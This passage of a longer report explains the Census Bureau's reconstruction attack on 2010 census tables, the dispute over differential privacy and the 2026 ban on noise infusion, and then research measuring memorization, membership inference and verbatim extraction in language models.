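The results differ for people unlike their neighbours. Abowd and colleagues looked separately at people whose race or ethnicity was not the most common on their block, who shared their sex and age group with no one else there, and whose block had only one possible reconstruction.

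| Method | Everyone, commercial list | Everyone, accurate list | Unique and unlike neighbours, commercial list | Unique and unlike neighbours, accurate list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction attack | 41.2% | 77.9% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Guess the most common group | 45.9% | 76.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Guess in proportion | 39.9% | 66.3% | 20.9% | 20.2% |

For these people, the published tables were almost as revealing as the swapped file, which would have given a precision of 96.4% with the commercial list. Swapping did protect some of them. The accurate list produced a match for only 2.42 million of the 3.36 million people in the group, and 2.30 million of those matches were correct. The attack therefore gave the right answer for about 68% of the group, and was nearly always right when it produced a match.

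The group makes up about 1.2% of the people in the study. Even if the attack had been right about every match in the group and the guesser wrong about every one, the gap between their national precision figures would have grown by less than a percentage point. The average can therefore look reassuring while more than two million people are exposed.

The effect also appears outside the most extreme cases. Nearly 24 million people lived on blocks with fewer than 100 residents and had a race and ethnicity other than the most common one on their block. For them, precision was above 50%, at least 32.6 percentage points higher than from guessing in proportion to each group's share of the block.

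### The critics

Several researchers dispute that the attack poses a serious threat. The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper argued in 2022 that it did no better than guessing, and Paul Francis reached a similar conclusion the same year. Abowd and colleagues accept this for the national figures but reply that it is not true for people unlike their neighbours, about whom guesses are nearly always wrong. They also say that Ruggles and Van Riper's method inflates the success of guessing by letting one record match many people.

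The reply is convincing about the people at greatest risk, but the critics are still partly right. Most of the tens of millions of Americans reported as reidentified are people whose race an attacker could have guessed from their neighbourhood. Under the Bureau's own leave-one-out standard, correct guesses about them are not breaches of confidentiality, so the reported total is a poor measure of harm.

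Muralidhar (2022) raises another objection in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, which responds to earlier Bureau results that put the number of reidentified people at 179 million. Muralidhar argues that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each would attach different identities to the records, so no particular reidentification is trustworthy. Abowd and colleagues say that later work by Muralidhar and Josep Domingo-Ferrer raises similar concerns.

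But we can be nearly certain about most records even when a huge number of solutions exist. If a million blocks each had two possible solutions and all the others had one, the country would have 2 to the power of one million possible reconstructions, a number with more than 300,000 digits, and most blocks would still be known exactly. The important measure is solution variability, which is how far the solutions can differ. It is zero for 97 million people. For the other 211 million, Muralidhar is right that the tables do not always determine a single solution.

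Abowd and colleagues also list Kenny and colleagues among those who consider the attack ineffective, and respond that the 2021 Kenny study does not separate statistical inferences from disclosures.

The dispute was still going in June 2026, when Ruggles told a reporter that the supposed danger of the old swapping method was "laughably exaggerated", according to The Center Square's *Census Bureau plans 2030 count as 2020 lawsuit continues* (2026). Part of the dispute is about what an attacker could know. Without the confidential responses, an outsider could prove that a record was in the swapped file but not that swapping had left it in place, and would have to estimate the error rate, perhaps with a small survey. Abowd and colleagues reject this remaining uncertainty as sufficient protection, and it would probably not matter much to an attacker who is right 95% of the time.

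Race and ethnicity may not be sensitive enough for their disclosure to matter, since many people's neighbours know them already. Abowd and colleagues chose them for illustration and say that the same approach could reveal whether a couple was in a same-sex marriage or whether a tenant had more people living in the home than the lease allowed. This is plausible, because the unused household tables contain such information and it is much harder to guess from the neighbourhood. But the study did not carry out that attack, so its precision is unknown. The Bureau also initiated, funded and supervised the research, which supports a decision it had already made. Outsiders can, however, rerun the reconstruction and the proof of uniqueness.

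### Attacks from outside the Bureau

Travis Dick, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, who did not have access to the confidential responses, published *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* in 2023. Their method repeatedly generates artificial datasets from random starting points and adjusts each one until its statistics are close to the published ones, rather than looking for a single exact solution. Records that recur across these datasets are more likely to be real, so the researchers can rank the reconstructed records by confidence.

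Such a ranking would be useful to someone who wants a few reliable victims rather than a complete list. But it could also have come from general knowledge of the population, since common kinds of people turn up often in any dataset. Dick and colleagues therefore compared their results with guesses based on the population the data came from. Their results were significantly better on both 2010 census data and data from the American Community Survey, the Bureau's large annual questionnaire. The improvement had to come from the statistics about each dataset.

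In *Generate-then-Verify*, a 2025 paper, Terrance Liu and colleagues studied tables that are too sparse to determine a whole dataset. Their attack generates a claim about some of the records, then uses integer programming to check whether it is true in every dataset that fits the tables. If it is, the claim is certain, even though most of the dataset remains unknown. Liu and colleagues found such claims in census data on households. This weakens the argument that an agency's data is safe as long as many reconstructions remain possible, because all of them may contain the same information about one household.

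### Swapping, suppression and noise

After breaking the 2010 protections, Abowd and colleagues ran the same attack on alternative protections applied to the 2010 responses. One swapped 5% of households and another swapped 50%. They also tested the system the Bureau built for the 2020 census, which adds random noise to the counts, creates new individual records from the noisy counts, and computes the published tables from those records. Differential privacy governs how much noise it adds.

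The table below covers the 908,000 people on the commercial list who were unique on their block and unlike their neighbours, and whose records could be reconstructed in only one way from the original 2010 tables.

| Protection | People matched | Correct matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 tables as published | 587,000 | 560,000 | 95.4% |
| Swapping 5% of households | 723,000 | 710,000 | 98.2% |
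| Swapping 50% of households | 485,000 | 371,000 | 76.4% |
| 2020 noise system | 193,000 | 42,000 | 21.7% |
| Guessing in proportion | 649,000 | 136,000 | 20.9% |

Swapping 5% of households gave less protection than the actual 2010 method because it did not concentrate on small blocks. Swapping half of all households still left the attacker correct about three times in four, and made most statistics far less accurate than the 2020 system did. Swapping protects only the households it moves and leaves the other records as exact as before.

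The noise alters the counts by sex and age, so the attacker can no longer find a match for most people. When there is a match, the race attached to it is about as reliable as a proportional guess. The same holds when the attacker has the individual records that the 2020-style tables are made from. Tables and microdata have the same protection under this system, so the Bureau no longer has to assume that tables are safer.

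The Bureau also considered suppression, or leaving some figures out. Under rules adapted from the 1980 census, it would have withheld up to 87.7% of the block-level tables for redistricting. Mapmakers need block counts because they build new voting districts from blocks, and nobody knows the district boundaries when the Bureau publishes the data. Suppression under these rules would still not have guaranteed protection, because a missing figure can be recovered by subtracting published figures from a total unless the agency withholds additional ones, which the 1980 rules did not require.

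### What the noise cost data users

The noise added to the 2020-style tables makes small counts unreliable. Abowd and colleagues compared records reconstructed from these tables with the true responses. The records agreed on sex, age group, race and ethnicity 8% of the time on blocks with fewer than ten people, and 76% of the time on blocks with at least 1,000. With the 2010 tables, the rate on the smallest blocks was 74%. The drop on those blocks measures protection as much as damage, and it exaggerates the effect on most users, who add up many blocks so that the errors partly cancel. But someone studying a single rural block has lost information that earlier censuses appeared to provide.

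Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) recounts that early tests alarmed many data users, who feared they would be unable to use the redistricting figures. Alabama sued in March 2021 to stop the Bureau from adding noise to those figures, and 16 other states supported the suit. According to Georgetown CCF's *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026), a court denied Alabama's request in June, and the state dropped the case. The Bureau released the data in August, and states across the country used them to draw their maps. The Bureau never added noise to the state populations that determine how many seats each state has in Congress.

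Accounts differ on how much the added noise damaged the 2020 data. Ruggles, who thinks the threat was exaggerated, also told The Center Square that the Bureau had added so little noise that the data were "virtually unaffected". That may be fair for cities and counties, but it is hard to reconcile with the results for small blocks. In the same story, the researcher Cory McCartan said that errors can grow when mapmakers draw districts from detailed racial data, though other kinds of census error are larger at the district level.

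The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines writes that some demographers admitted during the debate that reconstructing records from the tables was common practice. If so, they valued the old tables partly for the same precision that made the attack possible, and some users may have lost detail they were never supposed to have.

### The 2026 order

On June 4, 2026, the US Department of Commerce, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned the use of noise. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), also known as DAO 216-26, covers everything that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. It ranks three kinds of disclosure control:

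- Coarsening, which reduces detail by rounding, grouping or giving ranges, is the preferred method for all products.
- Suppression is a last resort, for cases in which the law prohibits coarsening or coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usability.
- Noise infusion, defined as adding random values to entries in a dataset, "shall not be used for any statistical product".

The order makes accurate and objective information the department's main goal and declares any use of noise inconsistent with its policies. It gives no evidence that noise has harmed a particular statistic and does not mention reconstruction. It also says the policy must not conflict with any law, so the Bureau must still keep individual answers confidential.

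Department spokesperson Kristen Eichamer told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public, that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the department's statistics, but she did not respond when NPR asked for examples. In August, the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) likewise cited concerns that noise had made the figures less accurate and less trustworthy. It also interpreted the ban broadly, to include record swapping and synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones). The Bureau had used swapping in the 1990, 2000 and 2010 censuses, so the order rules out both its older method and its newer one.

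Dwork, in *An American privacy emergency*, a July 2026 blog post signed by six other researchers including Abowd, argues that coarsening can destroy detail and still fail to protect anyone. The post imagines a county with two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each of which has one brewery and one bottling company. To avoid revealing any company's workforce, the Bureau publishes only totals that cover two companies. With invented figures, they might be:

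- 42 employees in beer-related companies in North Bend
- 38 employees in beer-related companies in South Bend
- 50 employees in the county's breweries
- 48 employees in its publicly owned companies, which are the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler

Adding the brewery and publicly owned totals counts the North Bend brewery twice and each South Bend company once. Subtracting the South Bend total therefore leaves twice the workforce of the North Bend brewery:

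$$\frac{50 + 48 - 38}{2} = 30$$

Subtraction gives the other three workforces: 12 at the North Bend bottler, 20 at the South Bend brewery and 18 at the South Bend bottler. Each total looked safe on its own, but combining them reveals the size of all four workforces.

The example shows that coarsening each table separately is not enough. The post comes close to suggesting that coarsening must always fail, but the example does not show that. The Bureau could leave out one of the totals or round them. If it rounded each to the nearest ten, the estimate for the North Bend brewery could be off by as much as 7.5 employees. But the reconstruction theorem also covers rounding errors, so to be safe the Bureau would have to publish much less or round much more.

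The 2010 attack supports this more strongly than the brewery example, because the 2010 block tables were already coarse in the order's sense. They gave totals and mostly grouped ages into ranges. The Bureau had also swapped records, which prevented a match for more than a quarter of the people in the most exposed group. Publishing equally detailed tables without swapping would make the attack more accurate, since every record the attack recovered with certainty would be a true response.

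Noise has drawbacks that Dwork's post does not discuss. A commenter, Simon Kissane, pointed out that the 2020 figures for Kiryas Joel, a Hasidic community in New York, include 17 Native Americans and 12 Native Hawaiians or Pacific Islanders. These people may exist, or the numbers may come from noise or mistakes on the forms. A reader of the table cannot tell which, whereas suppression at least makes it obvious when a number is missing.

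Dwork and the other signatories attribute the order to politics. They quote the Center for Renewing America, founded by White House budget director Russell Vought, which wrote that even with a citizenship question on the census it would be "impossible to ascertain the status of individuals" while differential privacy was in use. Georgetown CCF, a health policy center, infers that one aim of the ban is to help identify noncitizens. The order does not mention citizenship, and federal law makes it a crime to publish census data that identify an individual. Whatever the motive, exposing a citizenship answer would be more dangerous than exposing the race and ethnicity in the 2010 test.

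### What has happened since the order

Professional associations objected within two weeks. The Population Association of America and four other organizations issued *Statement on Commerce’s Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), which predicts less privacy, less usable data, or both. The Association of Public Data Users repeats the warning in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026). Abowd told NPR that the 2030 redistricting data would need a complete redesign and that most mapmakers would probably find the result unusable. Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) reports that in the Bureau's simulation, only about 10% of the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, a dataset on local employment, could be published without noise.

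Hart (2026) reports in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* that Census Bureau leaders told a statistics conference on August 2 that they were not discontinuing any data products. Two days later, the Bureau announced an indefinite delay to the one-year results of the 2025 American Community Survey. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organizations, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that the order had directly caused the delay.

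The delay was shorter than data users had feared. In October, the Census Bureau (2026) scheduled the release for October 29, covering areas with at least 65,000 people and, in less detail, those with at least 20,000. Figures for smaller places come from the survey's five-year results, which are the harder test of coarsening. On December 4, the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working toward releasing those in January 2027.

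The order does not apply to data already published, so the 2020 tables remain available with their noise. Outside researchers who use confidential records at secure federal data centers may keep using other methods in their own reports. The Bureau expects the American Community Survey to comply fully by 2029 and plans to release a trial version of its 2030 census data for public comment in mid-2027. A new administration could revoke the order before the 2030 count.

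The courts seem unlikely to settle the dispute soon. In September 2025, America First Legal, a group co-founded by the White House adviser Stephen Miller, went to court in Florida to challenge the 2020 census, partly because of differential privacy. Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* records that a three-judge court dismissed the case in February 2026 because it was filed too late, and dismissed a revised version in July because the plaintiffs lacked standing, a sufficient legal stake in the outcome. The plaintiffs appealed to the Supreme Court. The Department of Justice's *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm*, filed in October, asks the justices to uphold the dismissal. It presents the appeal as a dispute over the deadline for suing and over imputation, the use of statistics to fill in missing census answers. The Court could resolve both issues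 without deciding whether the Bureau may add noise to protect people.

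## Experiments that plant or withhold training records

A researcher can carry out the leave-one-out test almost literally by training a language model twice, once with a certain text and once without it, and comparing the two models on that text. A single pair of models proves little, though, because training involves chance, such as the order of the passages, so even two models trained on the same data differ slightly. Researchers therefore either plant text with random details and compare the model's results on those details with its results on others that could have been chosen, or train many models on randomly chosen data.

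### Canaries and exposure

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced canaries for this purpose in *The Secret Sharer* (2018), when language models were far smaller than today's. A researcher writes a sentence such as "my access code is" followed by six random digits, and adds it to the training data. After training, the researcher ranks all possible six-digit codes by the probability the model gives them in that sentence. If the planted code has rank r among the |Y| possible codes, its exposure is

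$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |Y| - \log_2 r$$

There are a million six-digit codes. A planted code that ranks first has an exposure of 19.9, the maximum. At rank 1,000 the exposure is about 10, and at rank 500,000, in the middle of the list, it is 1.

The codes that the researcher did not plant serve as a matched comparison. Because the planted code's digits were chosen at random, nothing else in the training data favours it, and its rank would be random without the canary. The probability of reaching an exposure of 10 or more by chance is 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The researcher therefore doesn't need to train a second model without the canary.

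Exposure can reveal a slight preference for the planted code even if the model never outputs it. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which uses canaries to study fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset), warns against treating exposure as the probability of recovering the code. If a model gives the planted code a probability of one in a thousand and every other code about one in a million, exposure is at its maximum, but someone asking for the code would get it only about once in a thousand attempts.

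Carlini and colleagues also tested Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails and was trained on billions of sequences. The method can therefore work on commercial systems, but only for someone who can add text to the training data, usually the developer.

### Counterfactual memorization

Canaries measure what happens to artificial text. To study real text, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues proposed a measure they call counterfactual memorization, in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021). It has the same structure as Feldman's memorization score, with performance on a whole text in place of the probability of a correct label. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates the definition:

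$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\bigl[L(A(S),x)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{S' \not\ni x}\bigl[L(A(S'),x)\bigr]$$

Here S and S′ are random subsets of the training data, A is the training method, and L measures how accurately a model predicts the text x. The first term is the average accuracy of models trained with x, and the second is the average accuracy of models trained without it. Suppose models correctly predict 98% of the tokens in a standard copyright notice if they trained on it and 97% if they did not. The score is 0.01, because the wording is easy to predict from other notices. If the figures for a club's membership list are 70% and 25%, the score is 0.45, and most of the models' accuracy on the list comes from training on it.

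Zhang and colleagues avoided retraining for every text by training many models on different random subsets of the data. Each text is in some subsets and missing from others, so they could compare models trained with and without any given text. According to the survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), they trained 400 models, and the texts with high memorization scores were mostly unconventional, such as passages in capital letters, tables, bulleted lists and multilingual text. They found memorization in all three text collections they studied.

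If a person's details appear on several pages, withholding one page does not remove those details from the training data. Each page could then have a score near zero even though the models have memorized the details, so a researcher would have to withhold all of those pages together.

### The Hubble models

Most studies with this much control have used small models. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) used larger models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, based on the design of Meta's Llama 3. They trained each size on 100 billion and on 500 billion tokens of filtered web text. For each combination, they trained a standard model and a "perturbed" one, whose training data also contained planted documents. The project took about 200,000 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors.

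The planted documents included passages from books and Wikipedia, headlines, court cases, chat logs and test questions. Others were biographies of invented people, each with nine details such as nationality, birthplace, university, date of birth, email address and a long random identifier. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned documents to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer documents at the higher counts. They first removed 7,540 web documents that matched the planted ones, to keep the counts accurate. The documents with zero copies show what a model can guess without training on them.

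The copies totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger. The perturbed models did as well as the standard ones on general tests, so a developer looking only at overall quality would not have noticed the memorization.

In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, an attacker who already had most of a biography could infer a missing detail nearly every time if the training data contained 16 copies of it. An attacker who had only the person's name did much worse. The pattern also differed between occupations, email addresses and random identifiers, so a model can retain one fact from a document and lose another.

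Some of the information could be recovered only indirectly. The chat logs contained randomly assigned usernames and remarks that reflected a persona. Given a username, the models chose the right persona from ten hardly more often than chance. But given the persona, the best attack chose the right username 34% of the time for chats that appeared 64 times, compared with 10% for guessing. Wei and colleagues describe all their measurements as lower bounds because an attack that fails in one direction may work in the other.

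**Dilution.** With the same number of copies, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than those trained on 100 billion on nearly all tasks. Sixteen copies amount to about one per 6 billion tokens in the smaller corpus and one per 31 billion in the larger. Wei and colleagues conclude that how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus determines the risk, and they recommend diluting sensitive data with more training text.

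This is good news for someone whose details appear on a fixed number of pages. But the experiment kept the number of copies constant while the corpus grew. A developer who collects more of the web may also collect more copies of the same phone number, so its relative frequency might not fall.

**Position in training.** Six more models with 1 billion parameters received the planted documents during only part of their training. By the study's measures, the final model had not memorized the documents if all the copies came in the first quarter, but if they came in the last quarter, it had memorized more than a model that received them throughout. Wei and colleagues therefore suggest placing sensitive data early. A developer can do this only with data it has already recognized as sensitive, and it could also leave that data out.

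A model's failure to answer questions about a fact is poor evidence that its weights no longer hold the information. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on twenty invented facts, one after another. When they trained each fact by repeating the same statement, the final model answered only 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly. Yet across 54 cases in which the model failed every question about a fact, a median of 69% of the original increase in the statement's log-probability remained. Hubble's early documents may have left much weaker traces, because they were followed by about 75 billion tokens of other text, a far longer period of forgetting.

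### Copies, model size and prompt length

Xiong and colleagues summarize research up to 2023, which found that memorization grew roughly with the logarithm of model size. It also grew roughly with the logarithm of the text's length, from 50 to 950 tokens. It grew more than proportionally with the number of copies, so a model would reproduce a text with ten copies more than ten times as often as a text with one. These results came from older models, and newer experiments have refined all three.

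The number of copies needed for memorization depends on the test. In Hubble's larger model trained on 100 billion tokens, Wikipedia passages with four copies were measurably more probable than passages left out of its training data. Differences in verbatim copying appeared only at 16 copies. On three of the planted question sets, a single copy raised accuracy.

Repeated records can expose a person's details even when the wording varies. Wei and colleagues trained models on biographies that another model had reworded differently each time. When biographies were repeated many times, an attacker with only a person's name had more success against the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the reworded biographies than against one trained on exact copies. People's details usually appear online in varied wording, so counting exact repeats probably underestimates how often a model has trained on the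 same fact.

Larger models still memorize more if the training data stay the same. Hubble's 8-billion-parameter models needed fewer copies of a text to memorize it than its 1-billion-parameter models did. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, trained models of different sizes on the same 8.3 million texts and could detect more of the training texts in larger models. But when they increased the data in proportion to model size, as developers commonly do, the trend disappeared. Their 85-million-parameter models were more vulnerable than those with about a billion parameters. Differences between individual training runs may explain part of this result, but it makes the older rule that larger models memorize more unsafe to apply on its own.

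A test with short prompts can miss text that the model has memorized, because a longer prompt narrows down which text the model should continue without adding anything to the weights. With Hubble's biographies, attackers likewise did better the more of the biography they had. A person's risk therefore depends partly on what the attacker already has, as it did in the census attack.

### Why simple membership tests mostly fail

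In membership inference, an attacker gives each text a score and concludes that texts with high scores were in the training data. Researchers often summarize the results with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen outside text. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

The simplest attack uses the model's loss, which is low when the model gives a text high probability. But a nursery rhyme may have a low loss without having been in the training data, and an unusual contract may have a high loss despite having been there. Other attacks that take little computation are designed to correct for this, for example by using only the least probable tokens, or by comparing the loss with how well ordinary compression software shrinks the text.

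Early evaluations made such attacks look better than they were. A benchmark called WikiMIA used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training texts and articles from after 2023 as outside texts. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recounts other researchers' finding that a classifier with access only to the words in each article, and not to the model, identified 94.7% of the older articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the newer ones. It was detecting the articles' age, which distorted the evaluation much as differences in ancestry had distorted the DNA test.

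Wang and colleagues built a fairer test from Pythia, a family of open models whose training data and order are public. They took a model partway through training and compared texts it had already processed with texts it had not yet reached. Because the developers had shuffled the data, the two groups differed only in whether the model had trained on them. Classifiers without access to the model did no better than chance at telling the groups apart, and neither did the attacks. Across six attacks and five model sizes, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the AUC ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, and no result was significantly above 0.5. The margin of error allows for a very small effect, but not for a useful attack.

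### Stronger attacks and their cost

Hayes and colleagues wanted to know whether the weak results came from cheap methods or from language models being hard to attack. They used the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which carries out something close to a leave-one-out test for each text. The attacker trains many reference models, about half of them with the text and half without it, and records the loss each one gives. If s is the loss of the model under attack, the score is

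$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(s)}{p_{\text{out}}(s)}$$

where p_in and p_out are bell curves fitted to the losses from models trained with and without the text. Suppose the average loss is 2.90 with the text and 2.95 without it, and both curves have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the model under attack has a loss of 2.88, that is about 2.5 times as likely if the text was in its training data. This is evidence, but it is far from proof.

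The study trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Most of the attacks used 128 reference models, each the same size as the target, so each of these attacks took roughly 128 times as much computation as training the target. For a model with 140 million parameters, that meant processing about 360 billion tokens. The attacker also needs to know how the developer trained the target and to have similar data. Few outsiders could do this to a commercial model, although an attacker can test millions of texts with one set of reference models.

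With realistic training, in which the model processes each text once, membership inference had an AUC between 0.55 and 0.70. Repetition made it much more accurate. For one small model, training twice on half the data instead of once on all of it raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74. For another model, trained on only about 500,000 texts, the AUC rose from 0.60 after one pass to 0.86 after two, and membership inference was nearly perfect after 13.

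Fine-tuning often involves small datasets and repeated passes, so it may be riskier than these averages for initial training suggest. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports an attack that trains no reference models and compares a fine-tuned model only with its original version. Against GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the attack detected 66.3% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 1% of outside texts. An earlier method detected 17.5%. The near-chance results on Pythia are therefore little reassurance for a company that fine-tunes a model on customer records.

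### How weak averages can hide reliable detections

Imagine an attack that identifies 5% of training texts with certainty and can only guess about the rest. Its AUC is

$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.5 = 0.525$$

which looks like almost total failure. For the people described in that 5% of texts, the attack never fails.

Hubble shows this with real models, because Wei and colleagues could group texts by number of copies. The table below gives the AUC of the simple loss attack on their largest model, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens.

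| Copies in training data | Passages from little-known books | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| All planted texts together | 0.629 | 0.692 |
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.538 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.652 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.897 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The attack is close to useless for texts that appear once and almost perfect for those that appear 64 times, so the combined figures make it look mediocre. It needs no reference models. Most web pages are presumably repeated only a few times, which fits the poor results on Pythia.

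The evidence of reliable detection is much weaker for texts without many copies. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA scored highest for Hayes and colleagues' 140-million-parameter model, 713 were training texts. Half of all the texts they tested were training texts, so the attack did better than guessing, but more than a quarter of its most confident claims were wrong. If only 1% of the candidates had been in the training data, only about 2% of texts with scores this high would be training texts.

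Many of the attack's classifications of individual texts are also unstable. Hayes and colleagues trained the same 302-million-parameter model 127 times on the same data, changing only the order. The AUC stayed close to 0.75. But when the attack was set to wrongly flag 2% of texts outside the training data, its classifications of 18.4% of training texts were statistically indistinguishable from coin tosses across the 127 models. A correct classification of one of those texts is partly luck, so it would be weak evidence in a lawsuit over whether a developer had trained on someone's diary.

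Detection also doesn't imply that anyone could extract the text from the model. For the 1,000 highest-scoring texts, the researchers gave the model 50 tokens and measured the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. The highest probability was about 0.7%, and for most texts the probability was less than one in 10⁴³.

### Differences from deployed models and real personal data

Hubble's largest corpus had 500 billion tokens, while Meta trained Llama 3 on about 30 times as many. Larger models memorize more, but training them on a larger corpus also dilutes each text. The experiments measure both effects but do not establish which is stronger at commercial scale. The models that Hayes and colleagues attacked were smaller still, and their results across sizes were too irregular to extrapolate with confidence.

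Planted text may also behave differently from real personal data. A canary with random digits is easy to measure because it resembles nothing else, and Zhang and colleagues found that models memorize unusual texts most. Canaries are therefore a reasonable stand-in for account numbers, but they may overstate how readily models memorize an ordinary paragraph about someone's life. Hubble's biographies are more realistic, but they follow a template and describe people about whom the web has no other information. They also always reach the model whole, whereas training software often cuts real documents in two.

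Real people's details are scattered across pages that mention the same employer, relatives or town, and these shared references might help a model link the details. Hubble provides only weak evidence of how much such context matters. Wei and colleagues expected models to memorize passages from popular books better because other web pages discuss those books more, but they found no noticeable difference at 1 billion parameters and only a slight one at 8 billion.

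## Text extracted from released models

Outsiders can give a released model the beginning of a text that was probably in its training data and check whether it produces the rest. They can do this even though they cannot retrain the model with that text left out and rarely know exactly what its developer trained it on.

### The standard test

The usual extraction test uses 100 tokens of training text. A researcher prompts the model with the first 50 and counts the passage as extracted if the model exactly reproduces the next 50, or about 38 English words. The model normally runs with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so the test gives the same result every time. Meta and Google, among others, report results from such tests when they release models.

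Chatbots generally pick tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers and a user can simply try again. To account for this, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, replaced the yes-or-no result with p, the probability that the model produces the correct 50 tokens in a single attempt. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then

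$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Nobody has to run the n attempts, because p is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to the 50 correct tokens.

In one example, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model fails to reproduce a passage under greedy decoding. The first 36 tokens match, but the model ranks the correct 37th token second, and after the wrong token the output diverges from the original. If the model instead samples from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, the probability p of reproducing the passage in one attempt is 16.2%. The chance of at least one success is about 65% after six attempts (1 − 0.838⁶) and 95% after 17. Someone looking for a phone number or a credit card number can often check each candidate by other means, so one success in 17 attempts may be enough.

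Hayes and colleagues ran both versions on 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, a collection of messages from the energy company's employees that is part of Pythia's training data. The 2.8-billion-parameter model reproduced 1.3% of the passages under greedy decoding and about 9% with a practically unlimited number of attempts. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 3.1% and 16.1%.

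The standard test can also overstate the risk from casual use. With the smaller model, it took more than 17 attempts per passage before the share of passages with at least a 50% chance of appearing came close to the share extracted by greedy decoding.

### Separating memorization from prediction

A capable model can sometimes continue a text correctly without having trained on it. Hayes and colleagues checked for this with 10,000 emails from a spam-filtering dataset that was not in Pythia's training data. After 500,000 attempts, 0.3% of those emails had at least a 90% chance of appearing verbatim, compared with 4.4% of the Enron passages. The gap is large, but Enron's office correspondence may differ from the spam-filtering emails in many other ways, and the check doesn't show how to decide whether a particular passage was memorized.

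In July 2026, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, turned such checks into a rule. The researcher first collects control texts that the model cannot have trained on but that otherwise resemble the passages under test, such as Wikipedia entries from after the training data ends. The same procedure then gives every text a score, for instance the probability p. With N control texts and an acceptable false-positive rate α, the threshold τ is the K-th highest control score:

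$$\tau = \text{score}_{(K)}, \qquad K = \lfloor \alpha(N+1) \rfloor$$

A passage counts as memorized only if its score is above τ. With 5,000 controls and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, K is 5, so τ is the fifth-highest control score. An unseen text of the same kind would score above τ at most 0.1% of the time.

Like the guessing baselines in the census study, this matched comparison is meant to separate disclosure from what anyone could have predicted. But it only approximates the leave-one-out test, because it compares similar texts rather than two models trained with and without the same text, and it can mislead if the two groups of texts are poorly matched. The model may also have memorized a passage that scores below the threshold.

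The comparison exposes faulty tests. Other researchers had proposed counting a text as memorized if they could find a prompt shorter than the text that makes the model output it. They found such a prompt for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues repeated the result with Meta's Llama 2, then also found one for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after Meta had trained the model. The test therefore cannot show that Llama 2 memorized the Gretzky line, though it may well have.

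Short passages cause a similar problem in ordinary tests. Cooper and colleagues took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2, an open model whose training data is public, and 5,000 from entries dated after that data ends. Given 50 tokens, the largest OLMo 2 model correctly produced the next 10 for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones. The second figure is the false-positive rate, so about 24% of the apparent extractions were false positives, though the comparison cannot identify which ones.

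With 50-token continuations, the model reproduced only 0.74% of the training passages, but the false-positive rate was 0.04%. The only false positive was a control passage whose text turned out to be in the training data.

Longer continuations are harder to reproduce but provide much better evidence of memorization. Cooper and colleagues counted a 10-token continuation as memorized only if the model gave it a probability above 0.95, because the model also gave very high probabilities to some continuations it had not been trained on. For a 50-token continuation, the threshold was only about nine in a million. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, and after subtracting the expected false positives, they found memorization in 2.64% of passages using 50-token continuations and 1.06% using 10-token ones.

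### Memorized text that nobody could sample

For whole books, the thresholds are far lower still. Cooper and colleagues tested four books from Books3, a collection that Meta used to train its Llama 3.1 models, and paired each with a newer book by the same author. They used Llama 3.1 70B to score every overlapping 50-token passage in both books. The highest score in the newer book became the threshold for the older one.

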